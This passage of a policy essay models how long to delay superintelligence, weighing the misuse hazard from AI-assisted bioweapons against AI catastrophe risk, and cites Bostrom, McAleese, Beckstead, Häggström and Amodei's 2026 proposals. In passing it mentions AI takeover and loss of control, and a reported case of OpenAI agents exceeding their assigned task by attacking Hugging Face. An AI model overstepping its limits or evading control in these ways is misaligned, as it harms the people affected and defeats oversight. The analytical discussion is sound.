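The experts in the first survey also thought that screening DNA orders and putting safeguards on models could bring the risk almost back to 0.3 per cent. AI models have since done about as well as top virology teams on written tests, so the condition for the 1.5 per cent forecast is at least partly met. People in the second survey gave much lower forecasts, but they were a different group, so this isn't clear evidence that experts changed their minds. The trial does seem to have reassured some of the second group,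 since 26 people lowered their forecasts after learning the result, while 9 raised them and 30 left them unchanged. Forecasts made before the result varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

None of these numbers can replace d, because they include accidents and cover outbreaks far smaller than the ones Clancy counts. But they suggest roughly how much AI might multiply the risk. If AI doubled the experts' d, it would be 0.077 per cent, still below the realistic model's break-even value of 0.13 per cent. If AI raised it fivefold, it would be 0.19 per cent, and the return on science would be negative even without counting the distant future. The superforecasters' d could rise about sixtyfold before the return turned negative. However, a pause in science would avert the extra risk only if the danger still depended on new biology, or if the pause also slowed AI.

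### Which forecasters to believe

Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates for three reasons. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. And in an earlier study, specialists' central estimates implied that the groups they assessed would carry out about 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but apparently only one took place.

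More recent evidence is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how both groups underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters did so by more, which counts against them on a danger that now depends partly on AI. But the superforecasters came closest on the laboratory trial. Their median forecast was that 16 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, while virologists expected 40 per cent. The actual figure was 5.2 per cent.

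This record gives little reason to favour the superforecasters by three to one, as Clancy does. With those odds, his rough calculation comes out against faster science once the future is valued at just under 2,000 years. With even odds, that threshold falls to about 900 years.

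## Would advanced AI arriving sooner protect people from one another?

Clancy's model of science ends when transformative AI arrives, because past trends may stop applying then. Some people expect AI to end the danger from human attackers. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. If one existed and reliably did what people wanted, it might design a vaccine within days, repair software before criminals found the flaws, and notice plots that police would miss. Each year of delay would then leave another year in which someone could release a pathogen. But a superintelligence might itself cause a catastrophe if its developers could not control it, and that risk should fall as they learn more. Whether misuse is a reason to want AI sooner depends on how large the two dangers are and how quickly each changes.

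### Which danger comes first

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the order in which advanced technologies arrive. McAleese explains in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) that if superintelligence comes first, people face only the risk from AI. If advanced biotechnology comes first, they have to survive the risk from it and then face the risk from AI as well.

Suppose that the arrival of some biological technology has a 5 per cent chance of ending civilization, and the arrival of superintelligence a 10 per cent chance. If the biological technology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the biological danger, the chance is 90 per cent. This advantage disappears if rushing leaves AI developers so unprepared that the risk from superintelligence rises to 15 per cent. McAleese sees this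 as the main problem with speeding up AI to change the order, and prefers to slow the other dangerous technologies.

In a 2015 analysis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead tried to estimate whether AI arriving sooner would raise or lower the total risk of human extinction. He used a survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophes, in which the median estimate was a 19 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe advanced AI would make them negligible. Each year sooner that AI arrived would then remove about 0.16 points of risk. If twenty more years of research would halve the risk from AI, losing one of those years would add 0.125 points, so faster development would slightly lower the total risk. If ten years were enough to halve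 it, losing a year would add 0.25 points, and faster development would raise the total risk.

Beckstead concluded that the effect was unclear. He had little confidence in the survey and guessed that the conference had attracted unusually worried people. He also noted that the even spread could mislead, because if AI were due in 2050 and some other dangerous technology in 2060, bringing AI forward would not reduce the other danger.

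The model's answer is clearer than Beckstead's for deliberate misuse by individuals. Most of the 14 points came from wars and from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which nobody has yet built. The survey put the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic, including one started by a state, at 2 per cent, or about 0.024 points a year. If that is the only danger counted, a year of preparation reduces risk by 0.125 points, about five times as much as a year's less exposure.

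McAleese started from a much higher risk, guessing that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. For the other dangers he used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates. Natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage together came to only about 0.003 per cent a year, so they gave almost no reason to hurry. Ord was more worried about future technologies, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century. Two further categories of man-made risk brought the total to about 8 per cent. Since that is close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI, McAleese left the answer open. He thought hurrying might help if the other risks were larger than the risk from AI, or growing.

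However, deciding whether to wait another year requires comparing yearly figures rather than the two totals. Eight per cent a century averages less than 0.1 per cent a year, while on McAleese's numbers a year of research lowers the risk by a full percentage point. By that comparison, it is safer to keep waiting until research stops lowering the risk, after about fifty years. The exception would be if a dangerous technology were about to arrive, because most of its risk might then fall in the next few years.

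### The best delay

A short calculation gives the best date for any set of estimates. Let h be the yearly hazard from misuse until superintelligence arrives, T the number of years until then, and r(T) the chance that its arrival causes a catastrophe. Assume for now that if the arrival goes well, it ends the danger from misuse. Then

probability of survival = e^(−hT) × (1 − r(T))

Waiting a little longer reduces the first factor at a proportional rate of h a year. It increases the second at a rate of −r′(T)/(1 − r(T)), where r′(T) is the yearly change in the risk from AI, a negative number if preparation helps. It pays to wait as long as the gain is larger than the loss, so at the best date the two are equal:

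−r′(T) = h(1 − r(T))

In an invented example, r starts at 10 per cent and halves every ten years. It then falls at a proportional rate of 0.0693 a year (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by ten), and the condition becomes

r = h / (h + 0.0693)

This is the level of AI risk at which people should stop waiting.

| Misuse hazard per year | Stop waiting when AI risk reaches | Best delay | Survival with the best delay |
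|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 28 years | 95.8% |
| 0.5% | 6.7% | 6 years | 90.6% |
| 1% | 12.6% (already below it) | none | 90% |

Survival without any delay is 90 per cent in every row. In the middle row the best delay adds only 0.6 percentage points, so a mistake of a few years in either direction hardly matters, but larger mistakes do matter. If people waited 28 years because they believed the hazard was 0.1 per cent when it was really 1 per cent, their chance of survival would be 74 per cent.

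The result also depends on the starting risk from AI. If that risk were 50 per cent, the best delay would be about 20 years, even with a misuse hazard of 1 per cent.

The two risks must refer to the same kind of loss, so if r is the chance of human extinction, h must be the yearly chance that misuse causes extinction. In the tournament forecasts that Clancy used, the experts' answers imply that engineered pandemics add about 0.023 per cent a year to extinction risk, and the superforecasters' answers imply about 0.00016 per cent. With the invented figures for AI, the best delay would be about 49 years using the experts' figure and about 120 years using the superforecasters'. If AI had since raised the risk to five times the experts' figure, the best delay would still be about 26 years.

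Those forecasts are old, and a collapse that left survivors might also be permanent, so the right value of h could be higher. But no delay is best only if h exceeds about 0.77 per cent a year, more than thirty times the experts' figure. Even if the risk from AI took a century to halve, h would have to exceed 0.077 per cent a year for no delay to be best. Misuse is therefore a weak reason to hurry, unless it is much more likely to end civilization than these forecasters thought or preparation achieves almost nothing.

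### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses almost the same mathematics but concludes that much less delay is justified. The main difference is that he counts death from all causes. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building one to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

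He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by giving them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would lengthen the average life if the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). If success added only 20 years to each life, that chance would have to be below 33 per cent.

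Bostrom then allows for delay. A remaining life of 40 years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which takes the place of h. Some of his results, without any discount on later years, are these:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | wait 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 2.6 years |
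| 50% | launch now | wait 9.4 years | wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | wait 14.3 years | wait 13.8 years | wait 4.6 years |

Long waits are best when the starting risk is high and research makes moderate progress. If research is very fast, the risk soon falls low enough to stop waiting, and if it is very slow, too many people die while waiting for a small reduction in risk.

Human attackers have little effect on these results, so Bostrom's case for speed rests on disease and ageing. If the risk halves every ten years, as in the invented example, his formula puts the point to stop waiting at a risk of about 26 per cent. Adding half a percentage point a year for misuse raises that only to 29 per cent. Attacks would have to kill about 200 million people a year on average to double the death rate in his model, and he finds that even a doubling shortens the best delay fairly modestly.

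It also depends on leaving out people who have not been born. In a note at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had also planned to work out the timing that minimizes existential risk, but set it aside for future work that might never get done. Ageing kills individuals without ending civilization, so that analysis would drop it from h. With only catastrophes left in h, the best delay could again be decades.

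In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom for publishing half of his analysis and postponing the rest. Häggström fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's conclusion as advice, even though Bostrom can say that he is only working out what one set of values implies. He also doubts that most people share those values. He thinks few would accept even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Many also care about future generations. He wants developers to have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build a superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

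Häggström is guessing about what people would say, but the guess is plausible, and Bostrom writes that his own analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The demand for consent is harder to apply than it looks, since delay also exposes people to dangers they didn't choose. But delay differs from development because a society that has waited can still decide to build advanced AI.

### When AI raises the hazard

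The formula assumes a constant h, but AI may raise h before superintelligence exists to lower it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, which would significantly increase the yearly risk of global catastrophe "for many years". Human decision-making would not speed up to match. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, leaders would have had about 31 hours to resolve it instead of 13 days.

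Besides engineered viruses, the paper describes drones the size of a large beetle, each carrying explosives or poison. A single large aircraft hangar could hold one for every person on Earth, and building a swarm currently costs much less than defending against one. Another possibility is bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which human immune systems have little ability to fight. No individual could make either today. An attacker might also use the AI itself. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, somebody set up a system called ChaosGPT with destructive goals. It did no known damage, but a far more capable system with the same goals could be very dangerous.

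If AI creates much of the hazard, developing all of AI sooner also brings the hazard sooner. Suppose the hazard, h, is 0.1 per cent a year until public models can guide an amateur through making a pandemic weapon, and 1 per cent a year from then on. If the risk from AI is still 10 per cent and halves every ten years, waiting is worthwhile only before that point. Under these assumptions, it makes sense to slow AI down until public models can give that guidance, and then to develop the protective system quickly.

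Bostrom, by contrast, recommends that developers move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He favors pausing then because he expects safety research to go fastest at that point, when researchers could test the real system instead of weaker predecessors and use its abilities in their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that.

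Such a pause would fall in the period when misuse might be most likely. Bostrom gives the spread of the ability to make new and deadlier bioweapons as one reason to keep the pause short. But if research really went that fast, a pause could be worthwhile even if the hazard from misuse was high. If the risk from AI was 10 per cent at the start of the pause and halved every year, a pause of some length would be better than none at any misuse hazard below about 7.7 per cent a year. At 1 per cent a year, the best length would be nearly three years.

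The two plans therefore differ on when a year of safety research would be most useful. Nobody has measured that, because the system doesn't exist. Developers could also lower the hazard during a pause by letting selected defenders use the new system to repair software or design vaccines, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### Who gets the protection

Superintelligence might not end the danger from attackers. McAleese says an aligned superintelligence could by definition eliminate all further risks, but that definition doesn't determine what the system's owners would ask it to do or how fast people could carry out its plans. Beckstead thought advanced AI might greatly reduce the danger from biological weapons but leave nuclear weapons able to destroy cities.

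There is less reason to hurry if superintelligence would remove only part of the risk. Suppose that people want to survive the next century, and that superintelligence lowers the yearly hazard from h to a smaller value, h₂, instead of to zero. A year's delay then adds h − h₂ to the risk, instead of h. In the invented example with a hazard of 1 per cent, the best delay was zero if AI removed the whole hazard, 6 years if it removed half, and 28 years if it removed a tenth.

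The time needed to install new defences doesn't change how long it is best to delay superintelligence. If the defences take five years to build after superintelligence arrives, people will be exposed for those five years whenever it arrives. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, that exposure would still cut the chance of survival by about 5 per cent.

Protection also depends on who controls the system. If everyone had a superintelligence that obeyed them, attackers would have one too, but if only a few people did, they could use it against everybody else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people could seize a country or an AI company with the help of systems well short of superintelligence. This danger would probably come before a takeover by AI itself, because an AI helping people seize power can build on the power they already have. The superintelligence would then belong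 to them, so nobody else could use it to take that power back. It might well protect the public from lone attackers, but the public would be living under a tyranny.

This possibility is part of r, the risk that the arrival goes badly, and it can count for or against delay. If half of the original 10 per cent is a danger of this kind and waiting doesn't reduce it, there is less to gain by waiting. At a misuse hazard of 0.1 per cent, the best delay falls from 28 years to 19, and at 0.5 per cent it falls from 6 years to none. But waiting could reduce this danger. In the same paper, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that agreements to share power, for example, are feasible only if people make them before AI takes off. They would use the time before then to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keep advanced AI available to many parties.

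### The dispute over pace in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his five co-authors don't think people can prevent superintelligence for ever. They want the United States and China to agree on a slowdown that each can verify, so that companies in several countries approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. The main reasons Axios lists are loss of control over AI, concentrated power, mass unemployment and governments' need for time. Attacks by individuals are not among them.

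Such attacks still affect whether the plan is a good one. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a ten-year delay improves the odds only if it lowers that chance enough to make up for ten more years of misuse:

| Misuse hazard per year | AI risk in 2040 must be below |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

This is probably too strict, because slower AI development should also slow the rise in the hazard. But one part of the plan might speed up that rise. Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about everything except their models' parameters, so that outsiders can check their work. Publishing the methods would also make it easier for others to build equally capable models and release them.

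Amodei reached a similar position from inside the industry. Häggström had earlier criticized him for insisting that pushing ahead was the only way. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks, including cyber attacks and bioterrorism, can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task when they attacked Hugging Face. Both reasons, however, concern AI systems more than human attackers.

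Amodei proposed three steps: placing independent evaluators permanently inside each company, setting common safety standards and limits on the pace of development among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for safety research. Under the formula, a two-year delay with a misuse hazard of 1 per cent a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI from 10 to about 8 per cent, so the delay is justified if Amodei is even roughly right.

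His plan's conditions on China would also affect misuse. The Indian Express reports that he wants to restrict exports of advanced chips, protect models better against theft, and stop rivals from distilling American models. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, these measures might delay the spread of dangerous abilities to individuals. Without them, a slowdown among the leading developers could shorten the time defenders have, because the followers would catch up sooner and release their models.

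The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal in some form, but others doubted it would work. In *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, says he expects commercial pressure to keep the models improving, and that China might go ahead if the United States stopped. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie says that people who believe they can control the speed are deluding themselves, and he isn't sure there would be much virtue in doing so.

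These objections are mainly about whether a slowdown is possible, but a failed attempt could also make misuse worse. Bostrom lists many ways this might happen, including work moving to less scrupulous developers, or governments exempting their armed forces and shifting research towards weapons. A pause would also prolong the danger from AI that people already have. In an extreme case, chips and methods would keep improving during the pause until dangerous models, or even a superintelligence, could run on consumer hardware. McAleese had the same fear in 2022, and thought it might be better to slow chip development as well.

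*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes principles for legislation. It also revealed a delay in training, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and how well the developer tests them.

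There is some evidence that safeguards matter. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports that Anthropic said in September it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. That is the company's own account, and it doesn't establish that the scientists meant any harm. Blocked users can turn to a model with weaker safeguards, so the misuse hazard depends heavily on the least careful developer whose model is good enough for the purpose. Careful companies can lower r by taking longer over their own systems, but they have much less control over h.

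Bostrom finds one kind of pause relatively attractive. A company that is ahead could use its lead for extra safety work, which would need no treaty, and the pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. He notes that such a lead is now only a few months. If the misuse hazard is 1 per cent a year, a four-month pause would reduce the chance of survival by about 0.3 per cent, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI from 10 per cent to below 9.7 per cent.
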